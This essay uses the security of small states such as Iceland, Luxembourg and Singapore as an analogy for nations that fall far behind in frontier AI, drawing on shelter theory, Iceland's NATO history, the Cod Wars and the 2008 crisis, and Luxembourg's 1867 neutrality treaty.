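# Small states' security as an analogy for weakness in the age of AI

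## The argument that weakness need not be dangerous

Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland are among the richest countries in the world, and any great power could overwhelm any of them. Luxembourg had 690,959 inhabitants on 1 January 2026, according to figures from STATEC, the national statistics office, reported by Chronicle.lu. It measures 82 kilometres from north to south and 57 from east to west, according to STATEC's *Luxembourg in Figures 2025* (2025). Singapore, an island city-state, had 6.21 million people in June 2026, of whom only 3.68 million were citizens, according to the Singapore government's *Overall Population* page. Iceland had 396,500 people at the end of June 2026, according to Statistics Iceland (2026).

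In 2024, output per head was more than 100,000 US dollars in Luxembourg and between 80,000 and 95,000 in Singapore and Iceland, roughly the level of the United States. Luxembourg's figure overstates how well off its residents are, because more than 200,000 people who work there live across the border and are not counted in its population. Living standards are still very good by more direct measures. Life expectancy at birth in Luxembourg was 85.2 years for women and 81.1 for men in 2025, and Statistics Iceland's *News archive* gives a total income of more than 10.5 million krónur per individual for the same year, around 80,000 dollars.

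Iceland has police and a coast guard but no armed forces, and Luxembourg has an army of around a thousand. Singapore, by contrast, conscripts its young men and could mobilize perhaps 300,000 people, most of them reservists. That force could inflict heavy losses on an invader, but it would not give Singapore much hope of winning a long war against China or the United States.

So it seems that a country can be nearly helpless against stronger ones and still be a very good place to live. This point has become more pressing because companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and most other countries may end up far behind. If Icelanders can live well without an army, perhaps the citizens of a country without frontier AI can live well too.

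### What makes a state small

Scholars have never agreed on what a small state is. European diplomats began using the idea about two centuries ago for the states that the great powers left out of their councils after 1815. The simplest modern approach sets a population ceiling, and Tom Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, shows how much the ceilings differ. The Commonwealth uses 1.5 million people, with exceptions, while the scholar David Vital proposed 10 million for developed states and 20 million for developing ones. Luxembourg and Iceland count as small under either rule. Singapore exceeds the Commonwealth's ceiling, although it founded the United Nations' Forum of Small States in 1992. Long objects to all such ceilings because a country does not change in any important way when its population grows from ten million to ten million and one.

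Other definitions go by what a state can do. The political scientist Robert Keohane called great powers "system-determining" and small states "system-ineffectual", meaning that small states act within an international system that their own choices do not alter. Matthias Maass, in a history of small-state survival since 1648 reviewed by Wivel (2019) in *Book review*, defines them as "units that are individually irrelevant to the states system". Still others go by how leaders see their own state, and count it as small if they think its security depends on outside help.

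Clive Archer, Alyson Bailes and Anders Wivel define a small state as "the weaker part in an asymmetric relationship", and Long builds on their work. On this definition, whether a state is small depends on which state it is dealing with. New Zealand is small in world politics but large to its neighbours in the Pacific islands. This relative definition makes the analogy with AI possible. Germany and Japan are big countries by any population threshold, and few people would compare them with Iceland. But relative to a country with far better AI, they might be as weak as Iceland is relative to larger states today.

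Here, a small state is one too weak to change the international system by itself, however rich its people are. This definition stays close to Keohane's and Maass's. A middle power has an advanced economy and some influence but no AI developer able to match the leaders. It is not a small state today, but the worry is that it could become something like one.

Relative power means what one party can do compared with what others can do to it, which is distinct from how well that party lives. If every income in Iceland doubled, Icelanders would live better, but their country could still do almost nothing to stop a large navy. Conversely, a poor country with nuclear weapons can have considerable relative power and a miserable population. Long makes a related distinction when he notes that many small states have become secure and rich, then asks whether they have any influence or whether their wellbeing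 still depends on the whims of great powers.

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules for others and enforce them. The United States has come closest since 1945, though never over the whole world. The rules-based order is the treaties, norms and institutions, mostly made after 1945, that limit what strong states may do to weak ones. Long credits the post-war system with norms against territorial conquest, the erosion of formal empires, and easier access for small states to trade, finance and alliances. Strong states still have more power within it. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have special rights, while small states have an equal vote only in the less powerful General Assembly and almost no voting weight in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

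### The argument in four premises

With those terms in hand, the case for not fearing weakness runs as follows.

1. Some states with negligible relative power are secure and prosperous.
2. Three things protect them: a patron, meaning a stronger state that helps them at a price; rules that restrain the strong; and being useful or hard to take.
3. These protections would still work for nations and people who fall far behind in AI.
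4. A life so protected lacks nothing that matters.

So falling far behind in AI need not be harmful.

The claim that weakness "need not" be dangerous requires only that some achievable arrangement would keep the weak safe and content, and a single good example is strong support for that. A government deciding whether to spend heavily on catching up needs to know whether that outcome is likely. The three countries are well known because they turned out well, so the odds cannot be estimated from them alone. That would require also counting the small states that had patrons, treaties or useful ports and disappeared anyway.

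It is hard to establish what protects small states, because the fortunate ones tend to have several kinds of protection. Iceland has a patron and belongs to international organisations; Singapore has an army and is useful to trade with. Nobody can tell from such cases alone which protection keeps a state safe, or whether one would be enough if the others failed. Maass and Long also disagree about where to look for an explanation. Maass explains survival mainly by the whole system, including how the great powers get along and which norms they accept. Long thinks the number of great powers matters less to a small state than its relations with the few much larger states it deals with most. If Maass is right, the thing to watch as AI advances is whether the norm against conquest survives. On Long's view, a country could do well in a lawless world if it had good relations with the leading power,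 or badly in an orderly one if those relations were poor.

Most of the dispute about AI is over whether small states' protections would carry over. Each protection depends on the interests or limits of somebody stronger. A patron helps because it wants something, perhaps a base or a loyal vote. Rules hold while the strong lose less by following them than by breaking them. A useful country stays useful until its customers can get the same thing elsewhere, and a country that is hard to take stays that way while an invader would lose soldiers and money it cares about. Very capable AI might change all of these conditions or none of them.

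The claim that a protected life lacks nothing that matters is different, because facts about armies or trade can't settle it. People who think it is enough to have enough will accept it fairly easily, but those who think living at another's mercy is bad in itself, even if the other never uses that power, will reject it while accepting all of the historical claims.

### Who comes close to the argument

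Tom Reed raised the main argument in a 2026 interview with Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Leicht had argued that most countries without frontier AI face a bleak future. Reed replied that the United States already outmatches most countries in most domains and that those countries are "doing kind of fine", and asked why things should be so bleak for France or England. He later added that Europeans would buy better products from American firms, perhaps at lower prices, so their purchasing power would probably rise, which did not sound catastrophic to him.

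This is a good question, but Reed asked it to draw out a guest and did not go on to defend the view. He also appealed to today's arrangement, in which American superiority is large but France still has nuclear weapons, a seat on the Security Council and a lot to sell. The argument mainly has to show that weakness need not be dangerous when the gap is much wider.

Leicht accepts part of this argument. He agrees that the near-term economics are not catastrophic and that growth and innovation usually benefit the world at first in an open market. His concern is leverage, the ability to impose a loss on a stronger party by withholding something it wants or by resisting it. Once the gap is wide enough, he thinks, a weaker country has very few ways to refuse a stronger one that wants its land, a military base or a natural resource, even if its own people are doing fine in absolute terms. He therefore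 accepts that weak states can be rich but doubts that their protections will last.

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, Tom Davidson thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He expects the middle powers to fall far behind by default, and as an illustration he imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of world output. Yet he also describes a future in which the citizens of the middle powers are "very rich absolutely" and live freely without American interference, although their countries matter little economically. Of the scenarios discussed here, this one is the most like Luxembourg's position today.

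But Davidson's citizens are safe only because somebody has built the superintelligence to refuse to crush middle powers, a protection no existing small state has had. He proposes it because he does not trust ordinary protections to hold if one country pulls far enough ahead. He also says that he lives in the United Kingdom and does not want it to become a supplicant of the United States, which suggests that he wants more than to be rich and left alone. Reed and Davidson each supply only part of the argument.

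### When seizing a weaker state pays

A rough piece of bookkeeping helps in judging whether a protection still works. A stronger state gains by seizing a weaker one when

V − C − R − T > 0

V is the value of what the stronger state takes. C is the cost of conquering and occupying the place. R is the losses that others impose in response, such as sanctions, a war with the victim's patron, or an arms build-up by frightened neighbours. T is the trade and cooperation with the weaker state that the stronger one loses. A boycott by other countries belongs under R, to avoid counting it twice.

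Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 10, C is 4, R is 5 and T is 3. Then 10 − 4 − 5 − 3 = −2, and a state that weighs gains against losses will not attack. If the stronger state no longer needs anything the weaker one sells, T drops to 0. The sum becomes 10 − 4 − 5 − 0 = 1, and attacking becomes worthwhile, even though the neighbours are no more hostile and the defences no weaker than before.

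The protections in the argument fit this sum fairly well. A patron raises R by threatening to fight or punish the attacker, and may raise C by stationing troops. Rules mostly raise R, because other states have agreed beforehand on what counts as an offence and can react together. A small state can also raise T by being useful and C by being hard to conquer.

Wealth tempts a conqueror less than one might think, because V is only what the conqueror can keep, which may be far less than the country earned before. Much of Luxembourg's income comes from banks and investment funds that could move their business elsewhere, and 46.6 per cent of its residents are foreign nationals, many of whom would have another country to go to. In Singapore 1.98 million people, nearly a third of the population, are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Oilfields and harbours can't leave, so a rich country that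 depends on skilled people and trust may be a worse prize than a poor one with minerals.

Davidson reasons the same way, informally, in the optimistic part of his case. He thinks the United States would give up little by binding itself not to seize other nations, because seizing them is not an important goal for it. In return, other nations would cooperate economically and would not attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war. In the terms above, V is small, T is worth keeping, and R could be enormous.

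The example with T at 0 changes only one term, but advanced AI might lower all three at once. Cheap automated forces would lower C. Machines that make what the small state used to sell would lower T. If the patron had also fallen behind, its threats would be less of a deterrent and R would shrink. If each term falls by just one unit, again with invented numbers, the sum is 10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = +1. The small state is then in as much danger as when it lost its usefulness altogether, even though no single protection has collapsed.

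V could also change, though it is hard to say in which direction. A state that can make almost anything at home may find little worth taking abroad. If V fell to 5 while the other terms stayed at their reduced values, the sum would be 5 − 3 − 4 − 2 = −4, and the small state would be safer than it was at the start. But AI cannot manufacture land, minerals or well-placed bases, which are the things on Leicht's list. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about weak countries comes from different guesses about V.

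### What the test leaves out

The test is useful for seeing which changes would matter and in which direction, but it is no good as a forecast, because its terms have no common unit and nobody can measure them before the event.

The test also assumes that the attacker values territory roughly by the income it would bring. A leader who believes that a territory historically belongs to his nation may value it more than its income can explain. One can include this in V by saying that the land is worth 30 to him, but then the test can explain any war after the fact and cannot rule one out beforehand. Rivalry causes a similar problem. A place with no value of its own may be worth taking to keep an enemy from getting it first, and its inhabitants can do little about that because the quarrel is between other people.

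The calculation treats the stronger state as a single actor. But a ruler who takes most of V while conscripts and taxpayers bear C may gain from an attack that is a disaster for his country.

Leaders also get the numbers wrong, and they decide whether to attack from their estimates, before the true figures are known. In the original example, seizing the small state leaves the attacker at −2. But if he expects to lose only 1 in conquering it, when he will really lose 4, he calculates a gain of 10 − 1 − 5 − 3 = +1 and invades. The state is then occupied, even though the attacker ends up worse off too. A small state therefore has to look protected as well as be protected, and a patron's vague promise may be worth little even if the patron would have kept it. New technology makes such errors more likely, because nobody has yet seen how the new weapons perform.

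The largest omission is coercion short of seizure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stronger state wants a military base on the weaker one's territory, and that the base is worth 2 to it. It threatens to cut off trade if the weaker state refuses, which would cost the stronger state 1 and the weaker state 20. The weaker state would give up 6 to avoid the base, but not 20, so it gives way. Leicht makes this point about AI when he says that the United States could cut a dependent country off at much lower cost to itself than that country could threaten in return. In this example, the threat works without an embargo or any fighting. The small state keeps its formal independence, its seat at the United Nations and its high incomes, and the sum for seizing it still comes to −2.

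## Shelter from stronger states: Iceland

Other countries have provided most of Iceland's military protection since 1940, at first against its wishes. Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, and his colleague Sverrir Steinsson have built shelter theory, a theory of small states, largely from this history.

### What shelter consists of

*The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) starts from what a small population cannot easily provide for itself. A small state cannot field a large army or staff embassies all over the world. It sells a few products abroad, so a slump in those markets hits it hard, and it produces fewer new ideas than a large society does.

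They describe a kind of help for each weakness. Political shelter is military protection, diplomatic backing and international rules against aggression. Economic shelter can be aid, cheap loans, a shared currency or access to a bigger market. Societal shelter is the inflow of people, education and ideas that keeps a small society from stagnating. Access to another country's frontier AI would presumably be a mixture of economic and societal shelter.

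A stronger state can help a small one before, during or after a crisis. Help beforehand makes a crisis less likely, as when a foreign base deters an invader. Help during a crisis absorbs some of the shock, as when a foreign central bank lends currency to a country whose banks are failing. Help afterwards speeds recovery, for instance by letting people who have lost their jobs work in a neighbouring country. A state that helps at one stage may not help at another.

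Patrons also attach conditions. A sheltered state may have to give up some control of its resources or follow a foreign policy it would not have chosen, and its people may come to see the arrangement as an intolerable loss of independence. Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if its benefits to the small state outweigh these costs. They add that small states have often left or changed such relationships when the benefits ran out.

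An ordinary military alliance is narrower than shelter. In realist theories, which explain what states do mainly by their need for security, states join alliances to avoid attack and keep their independence. *Small States and Shelter Theory* (Thorhallsson, Steinsson and Kristinsson, 2018) argues that small states also want markets, loans and administrative help, and will give up a good deal of sovereignty for them because they may not prosper otherwise. Thorhallsson and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to territories that are not states, such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which remain in the Danish kingdom partly because they rely on Danish money.

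They also think that a large state and a small one can cooperate more easily than two large ones. Rivals worry that a deal will help the other side more, but the United States had little reason to fear that Iceland would overtake it.

Shelter also differs from bandwagoning, which is siding with the strongest or most threatening state because resisting it would be worse. *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson 2017) reports that Stephen Walt thought weaker states were more likely to bandwagon, while Eric Labs argued that they do it as rarely as great powers. A country that bandwagons out of fear mostly wants the strong state to leave it alone, whereas one that seeks shelter wants the strong state to get involved. The treaty may look the same in both cases, so one has to know why the government signed it to tell them apart.

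A small state that ties itself closely to a patron risks entrapment, being dragged into the patron's quarrels, while one that keeps its distance risks abandonment when it needs help. In *Small states shelter diplomacy*, Pedersen (2023) argues that well-designed shelter can limit both risks, which would make it a middle way between bandwagoning and staying out of other countries' arrangements.

### From neutrality to an American base

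Iceland began the Second World War without a stronger state to protect it. It was a sovereign state of about 120,000 people that shared a king with Denmark, and it had been neutral since 1918. After Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, Britain offered to protect Iceland, and the Icelandic government declined. British troops landed in Reykjavík on 10 May anyway. The government protested and then asked Icelanders to treat the soldiers as guests.

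Britain mainly wanted to keep Germany from using Iceland against Atlantic shipping, and it landed easily because Iceland had no army. So neutrality and distance stopped protecting Iceland once it became useful to both sides in a war between great powers. The occupation was mild, largely because Britain got there first.

American troops began to replace the British in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war. Iceland agreed, although it was in a poor position to refuse with British soldiers already in the country. It also got an agreement on defence, trade and economic assistance. According to Thorhallsson's *A small state in world politics* (2018), the foreign forces spent so much that Iceland was among the world's wealthiest nations by the end of the war. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call Iceland lucky to have become strategically important, although they also say that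 being remote and unimportant can be a blessing.

In 1945 the United States asked to lease bases in Iceland for 99 years. Iceland refused, and American troops left by 1947. In 1949 Iceland became a founding member of NATO, while protesters rioted outside parliament. In 1951, during the Korean War, it signed a defence agreement with the United States, and American forces returned. Thorhallsson writes that Iceland's ruling class wanted protection from Icelandic socialists as well as from the Soviet Union and Germany. A patron can therefore help a government against its domestic opponents as well as defend the country, and these two kinds of help don't benefit all its people equally.

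Iceland received more Marshall aid per head than any other country, and the United States gave it nearly as much again in the late 1950s. American officials also intervened at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank so that Iceland could get around their loan criteria. The base accounted for 2 to 5 per cent of Iceland's output, according to Thorhallsson's *Shelter Theory and Iceland*, and the Americans paid to run the country's main airport, at Keflavík.

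Some of this help looks like payment for letting American troops stay. In 1956 Iceland's parliament called for the troops to leave. The government dropped the demand later that year, and American loans followed.

### The Cod Wars

Iceland used the base as leverage against Britain in the Cod Wars, four disputes over fishing between 1952 and 1976. It extended the waters reserved for its own boats from 3 nautical miles to 4, then to 12, 50 and 200. British trawlers had fished there for generations, and Britain rejected each extension. In the 1970s Iceland's coast guard cut British trawlers' nets, the Royal Navy sent frigates to protect the trawlers, and ships rammed each other.

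Iceland couldn't have won a naval war, but it could threaten to leave NATO and close the American base at Keflavík, which the alliance relied on to track Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. Britain's allies wanted a settlement more than a British victory, because the base mattered to the whole alliance while fishing in Icelandic waters mattered a lot to only a few British ports. Each fishing dispute ended largely on Iceland's terms.

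The threat was believable because many Icelanders wanted the Americans to leave. Thorhallsson and Steinsson observe that a strategically important small ally can expect the most from its larger partners when its loyalty is wavering. Thorhallsson also counts the bitter domestic quarrel over the base among the main drawbacks of American shelter. If both points are right, the quarrel harmed Iceland but also gave it bargaining power.

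It is less clear how much the base affected the outcome. In one paper Thorhallsson writes that Iceland's strategic importance gave it enough leverage to win all four disputes, while in the other he says only that American and NATO support helped. The weaker claim seems safer, since other factors also helped Iceland. Fish made up most of its exports, so Iceland was willing to endure more than Britain. International opinion was also moving towards 200-mile limits, and Britain claimed one itself soon after the last dispute.

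The Cod Wars also show little about what Iceland could have refused the United States, because the United States had no great interest in the fish. Iceland did refuse the leases in 1945, but American troops returned six years later.

### The patron leaves

In 2006 the United States closed the base. The Soviet Union had been gone for fifteen years, and American forces had other uses for their aircraft. Iceland objected strongly and never accepted that it no longer needed American troops. But it had nothing to bargain with, because the threat it had used to frighten its allies thirty years earlier was to close the base, and the Americans now wanted to close it themselves.

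So Iceland gained shelter when its patron needed the site and lost it when that need ended, and it had little control over the timing. Thorhallsson reported that by 2019 the United States was again increasing its military activity in and around Iceland because of Russian activity in the North Atlantic.

The 1951 agreement stayed in force after the withdrawal, and American fighters still visited regularly. NATO allies such as France and Germany took turns patrolling the airspace. Iceland made agreements with Britain, Denmark, Norway and Canada on the security of its waters, and it adopted its first defence budget. Its coast guard came to run the air-defence system.

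Nobody attacked Iceland after the Americans left in 2006, but that may not be because the remaining guarantees were enough. Thorhallsson writes that Iceland was never under imminent military threat, and he attributes its search for new protectors to how Icelanders saw their own position. If no one was planning to attack, we can't use Iceland's safety to judge how well a weakened guarantee deters an attacker.

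### The bank collapse and its lenders

Iceland's three biggest banks, whose assets were worth many times the country's annual output, failed within days of each other in October 2008. Iceland's central bank had asked the United States Federal Reserve for a currency swap, in which one central bank lends its currency against another's. The Federal Reserve had given swaps to Switzerland and other Nordic countries, but by Thorhallsson's account it refused Iceland. The American ambassador in Reykjavík suggested that the United States consider helping, because it would be bad for NATO if Iceland were beholden to Russia. The United States offered nothing, and American officials were relieved when Russia hinted that it might lend the money, but no Russian loan followed.

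Thorhallsson says the United States deserted Iceland because the island no longer mattered strategically. There may also have been a financial reason. Iceland's banks were so big compared with its economy that a currency swap of the size other Nordic countries received might not have saved them, and a cautious lender could have refused for that reason alone.

Other lenders were willing to help, on conditions. The IMF approved about 2.1 billion dollars in November 2008, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden agreed to lend about 2.5 billion more. Poland and the Faroe Islands, whose population was under 50,000, lent smaller sums. Thorhallsson thinks Iceland would have found it even harder to get the IMF's help without the Nordic loans. The European Union and its central bank turned Iceland down because it was not a member state.

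The Icesave dispute showed the limits of help from friends. Icesave was an online savings account that one of the failed banks had sold to British and Dutch customers. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the bank's British assets. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and then demanded that Iceland repay nearly 4 billion euros, about 12,000 euros for every Icelander. They and the Nordic countries held up the IMF's money to press the demand. Norway, Sweden and the others had closer ties to Britain, the Netherlands and the EU than to Iceland, and in Thorhallsson's view they valued those ties more.

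Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums, by more than nine to one in 2010 and by about three to two in 2011. The dispute then went to the EFTA Court, which serves Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. These countries belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) but are not in the EU. In January 2013 the court ruled for Iceland. The judges held that EU law obliged the state to set up a guarantee scheme for depositors, but not to pay depositors itself when a crisis on this scale overwhelmed the scheme. The failed bank's assets later covered most of what Britain and the Netherlands had paid out.

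Thorhallsson says that EEA membership gives Iceland neither political shelter nor economic help in a crisis. It brought no loan in 2008. But the court that ruled for Iceland against the wishes of two larger states exists because of the EEA, and Iceland did not need a patron to take its side there.

The EEA also helped cause the crisis. It opened Iceland to the free movement of capital, and Icelandic governments, unlike Norway's, did not use the safeguards the agreement allowed. Iceland had to apply rules that it had no vote on and that did not always suit such a small country.

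Societal ties helped with the recovery. Under a Nordic agreement extended to Iceland in 1982, Icelanders could take jobs in the other Nordic countries without special permission, and many left, especially for Norway. Iceland's population, which had been growing by more than 2.5 per cent a year, fell by 0.5 per cent in 2009. Emigration eased pressure on the labour market and the government's budget.

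Iceland also had its own means of recovery. The króna lost much of its value, making exports and holidays in Iceland cheaper, and the government restricted the movement of money out of the country. Opponents of EU membership credit the separate currency for the country's quick return to growth. Thorhallsson and Steinsson point out that Ireland, which belonged to the EU and the euro, got help faster than Iceland. But Irish taxpayers also took on much of their banks' losses, whereas in Iceland foreign creditors bore more of them.

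Dependence continued to constrain Iceland after it recovered. In 2015 the government considered dropping its support for Western sanctions on Russia because Russia had retaliated by restricting imports of Icelandic fish. About a tenth of Iceland's marine exports had gone to Russia the year before. The government kept the sanctions because Iceland depended on the United States and NATO for defence and on the EU for trade. But it stopped joining the EU's public declarations renewing the sanctions, apparently hoping Russia would relent.

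### Iceland in 2026

Iceland remains in NATO and the EEA, and its defence still rests on its 1951 agreement with the United States. But President Donald Trump has repeatedly talked of taking control of Greenland, the large Danish territory to Iceland's west, and has sometimes called it Iceland by mistake, according to Mint's *'Fishing, sovereignty and economic policy'*. The United States is therefore threatening the territory of another of its allies. American protection may still deter other countries from attacking Iceland, but it does not restrain the United States itself.

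Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir's government responded by bringing forward a referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. Iceland had applied in 2009, nine months after its banks failed, and a new government froze the talks in 2013 when the economy was recovering. Frostadóttir's government had planned the referendum for 2027 but moved it to 29 August 2026 amid the tension over Greenland. The Brussels Times' *Iceland's referendum on EU accession set for 29 August* reported that parliament approved the vote by 34 to 8, with 14 abstentions.

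The government lost the vote by 52.8 per cent to 47.2. Outlook India's *Icelanders Reject Bid To Reopen EU Membership Negotiations* gives final figures of 118,040 votes against resuming talks and 105,339 in favour, with a turnout of 82.6 per cent. Only Reykjavík had a majority in favour, according to PBS's *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*. The vote was advisory, but the government has said it will respect the result, and Frostadóttir had promised beforehand not to raise the question again before her term ends in 2028.

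Some supporters of the talks had argued that closer ties with Europe would bring solidarity if Trump's threats grew worse. Fishing seems to have mattered more. Mint reported that about 90 per cent of fisheries companies opposed membership because they feared the EU would open Icelandic waters to foreign fleets. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *3 Questions on Iceland's EU referendum result to Kikka Sigurðardóttir* (2026), Sigurðardóttir, who leads Iceland's Greens, also blamed a lack of urgency. Icelanders already had access to the single market through the EEA, and the American threat may still have seemed remote to them.

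### Whether shelter theory could be wrong

The referendum did not test shelter theory if either result would have agreed with it. Thorhallsson and Steinsson expect small states to seek shelter when a crisis exposes their weakness, and they cite Sweden and Finland, which joined the EU soon after economic crises in the 1990s. Iceland's application in 2009 fits this pattern, and a vote for new talks while its patron was threatening a neighbour would have fitted too. But one can also explain the vote against talks by saying that Icelanders thought they would have to give up too much sovereignty and control over fishing.

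The definition of shelter makes this problem worse. If a relationship counts as shelter only when the benefits outweigh the costs, then shelter is good for small states by definition, and a patron that exploits a small state was never providing it. So many kinds of help also count, from air patrols to university places, that almost any small country that does well will turn out to have had some. Pedersen calls the theory promising but says that scholars have not properly tested it, and that it does not explain how shelter differs from free-riding on someone else's power.

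Iceland's history cannot settle the matter either, because Iceland is one of the cases the theory was made to explain, as Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson (2016) acknowledge in *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'*.

The theory's defenders have at least a partial answer. Thorhallsson, Steinsson and Kristinsson say that their theory makes different predictions from realism. They expect small states to give up sovereignty willingly, and small political units to try to leave an arrangement once its costs exceed its benefits. Those predictions could be proved wrong, provided that somebody measures the costs and benefits before seeing what the state does. Wivel and Ingebritsen (2018), in *Why shelter theory matters*, suggest treating shelter theory as an "ideal type", a simplified model with which to compare real cases. That makes it useful for describing what happened to Iceland, but gives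 up some of Thorhallsson and his co-authors' ambition to predict what small states will do.

Thorhallsson and Steinsson expect the prosperity of small states to depend strongly on the nature and depth of their shelter. In 2018 Thorhallsson judged that Iceland had still found nothing comparable to the American shelter it had lost, yet by then its economy had recovered and was growing quickly. Partial help from the IMF, the Nordic countries and the EEA may have been enough, or a rich and well-educated country that nobody wants to invade may need less shelter than the theory suggests. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to look at small states that lost a patron while a stronger neighbour wanted their land, and Iceland has not been in that position.

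## Protection by treaties, norms and institutions: Luxembourg

Luxembourg lost its protector in 1866, when Prussia's war with Austria broke up the German Confederation. Luxembourg had belonged to this defensive league of German states, and Prussian soldiers held its fortress on the league's behalf. Napoleon III of France, who wanted compensation for Prussia's growing power, tried to buy Luxembourg from its grand duke, who was also king of the Netherlands. The king backed out when Prussia objected. France then demanded that the Prussian garrison leave, and the two countries came close to war in the spring of 1867.

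The great powers settled the quarrel in London that May. They declared Luxembourg permanently neutral, Prussia agreed to withdraw its soldiers, and the fortress had to be demolished. Luxembourg was now protected by a treaty signed by several powers, including the two most likely to invade it, rather than by a new patron.

### What happens to a state that breaks its word

The promises that protect small states differ in what happens to a state that breaks them. Under a guarantee, other states promise to act against the offender, if necessary by going to war. An assurance is weaker because the states that give it promise only to leave the small state alone, so if one of them attacks, the others owe the victim little.

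A norm is a rule that most states accept and expect one another to follow, whether or not they have signed a treaty. If a state breaks a norm, the others decide how to respond, with anything from a speech at the United Nations to severe sanctions. An institution is a standing organisation with members and procedures. If a member breaks its rules, the others already have a way to respond, and the member can lose votes, money or access to a market.

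Treaties, norms and institutions overlap. The United Nations Charter, for example, is a treaty that prohibits conquest and establishes an institution, the Security Council, to enforce that norm. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control over launching them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in December 1994 it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and to consult if a dispute arose about these promises. They also promised to seek Security Council help for Ukraine, but only if it faced nuclear aggression or the threat of it. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in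 the English text because they used "guarantees" for the commitment to NATO allies, but the Russian and Ukrainian texts use a word that ordinarily means "guarantees".

Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, and Russia stayed away. Britain and the United States did not break the memorandum by declining to fight, since they had never promised to. The memorandum did not require them to send the weapons they later supplied, so a new American president could stop the American shipments without breaking it.

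### What "collective" meant in 1867

The London treaty placed Luxembourg's neutrality under the "collective Guarantee" of the powers. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in June 1867 that this was "limited liability", according to Hansard. Luxembourg could call on the signatories to act together, but not on any one of them to act alone. The treaty gave Britain the right to go to war for Luxembourg but did not oblige it to.

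Stanley's father, the Earl of Derby, who was prime minister, defended this reading in the House of Lords with a precedent. In 1856 seven powers had guaranteed the Ottoman Empire's independence "in common". Fifteen days later Britain, France and Austria signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally" and agreeing to treat any violation as a cause for war. According to Hansard, Derby argued that the second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each power separately.

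The negotiations partly support him. The Prussian ambassador had asked for the protection Belgium had enjoyed since 1839, which Derby agreed bound each guarantor individually. *Why We Are at War* (Barker, Davis and colleagues, 1914), a defence of British policy by six Oxford historians, reports that Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, first proposed a "formal and individual" guarantee and that Stanley had the wording changed. But Derby told the Lords that Prussia itself had asked for a collective guarantee. Whoever chose the wording, the negotiators knew of a stronger form and did not use it, so the British reading of the text was reasonable.

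It also left Luxembourg with very little protection. Lord Houghton pointed out that the only likely invaders, France and Prussia, had both signed. If the guarantors could act only when all of them agreed, a guarantor that invaded could block action against itself. The treaty would then protect Luxembourg only against countries that had not signed, such as Spain or Greece, which nobody expected to invade. The Duke of Argyll preferred a stronger reading, in which Britain would be legally bound to act if all the other guarantors called on it to join them against the offender. Derby's account ruled this out, because he said that after a violation each of the others could decide for itself what to do. A week after the signing, The Spectator complained that ministers had either pretended to give a security they had not given or taken on a more dangerous duty than the one to Belgium.

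Stanley defended the treaty on practical grounds. He was certain that France and Prussia would have fought at once if Britain had refused to sign, and he thought every month gained would let tempers cool. He also pointed out that without its fortress, Luxembourg had lost nearly all its value as a prize. In the sum for seizing a weaker state, the treaty lowered V, what an invader would gain, and slightly raised R, what others would do in response. Stanley seems to have expected more from the first effect.

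The arrangement lasted 47 years. France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and Bismarck complained that Luxembourg was helping French soldiers get home, but the Prussian army respected the border. *Forever small?* (Kolnberger, 2024) describes neutral Luxembourg as a buffer that each side accepted because it kept the other out.

Luxembourg, though weak, also prospered in those years, while two much stronger neighbours prepared for another war. It had joined the Zollverein, the German customs union, in 1842, and its share of the customs revenue made up about a quarter of the government's income. From the 1870s it required companies to smelt at least a third of the iron ore they mined in Luxembourg within the country, and foreign firms built up a steel industry.

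### Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914

German troops entered Luxembourg on Sunday 2 August 1914, the same day Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army through. Germany planned to go round the fortresses on France's eastern frontier. Luxembourg lay on the roads between the two wings of the invading force, which made its land valuable again even without a fortress.

Luxembourg protested to the guarantors. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had officials examine the 1867 treaty. *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes his conclusion that Britain had no duty to act. Belgium refused the German demand, and German troops crossed its border on 4 August. Britain declared war on Germany that night.

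Germany invaded neutral Luxembourg and Belgium within days of each other, and Britain fought for Belgium, which had the individual guarantee. The guarantee may not be the only reason, because Britain also had a much greater interest in Belgium, which faces it across the sea. In Hansard (1914), Grey warned the Commons that if France lost the war and Belgium fell under German control, the Netherlands and Denmark would follow. He also quoted William Gladstone, prime minister in 1870, who had refused to accept that a guarantee binds every party to it whatever its circumstances. Barker and colleagues wrote that Britain had never taken responsibility for small states beyond the reach of its navy, and that Luxembourg had to look first to France for protection.

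Some guarantors had failed to act on an individual guarantee before. Derby himself told the Lords that when Belgium asked the five powers to enforce its treaty in 1832, Britain and France used force while Austria, Prussia and Russia declined. So the wording probably mattered less in 1914 than it appears to. It gave Britain a respectable reason to do what it already preferred, since it was reluctant to fight over Luxembourg and keen to fight over Belgium. The two cases differ in both treaty wording and strategic value, so comparing them can't show how much each factor mattered.

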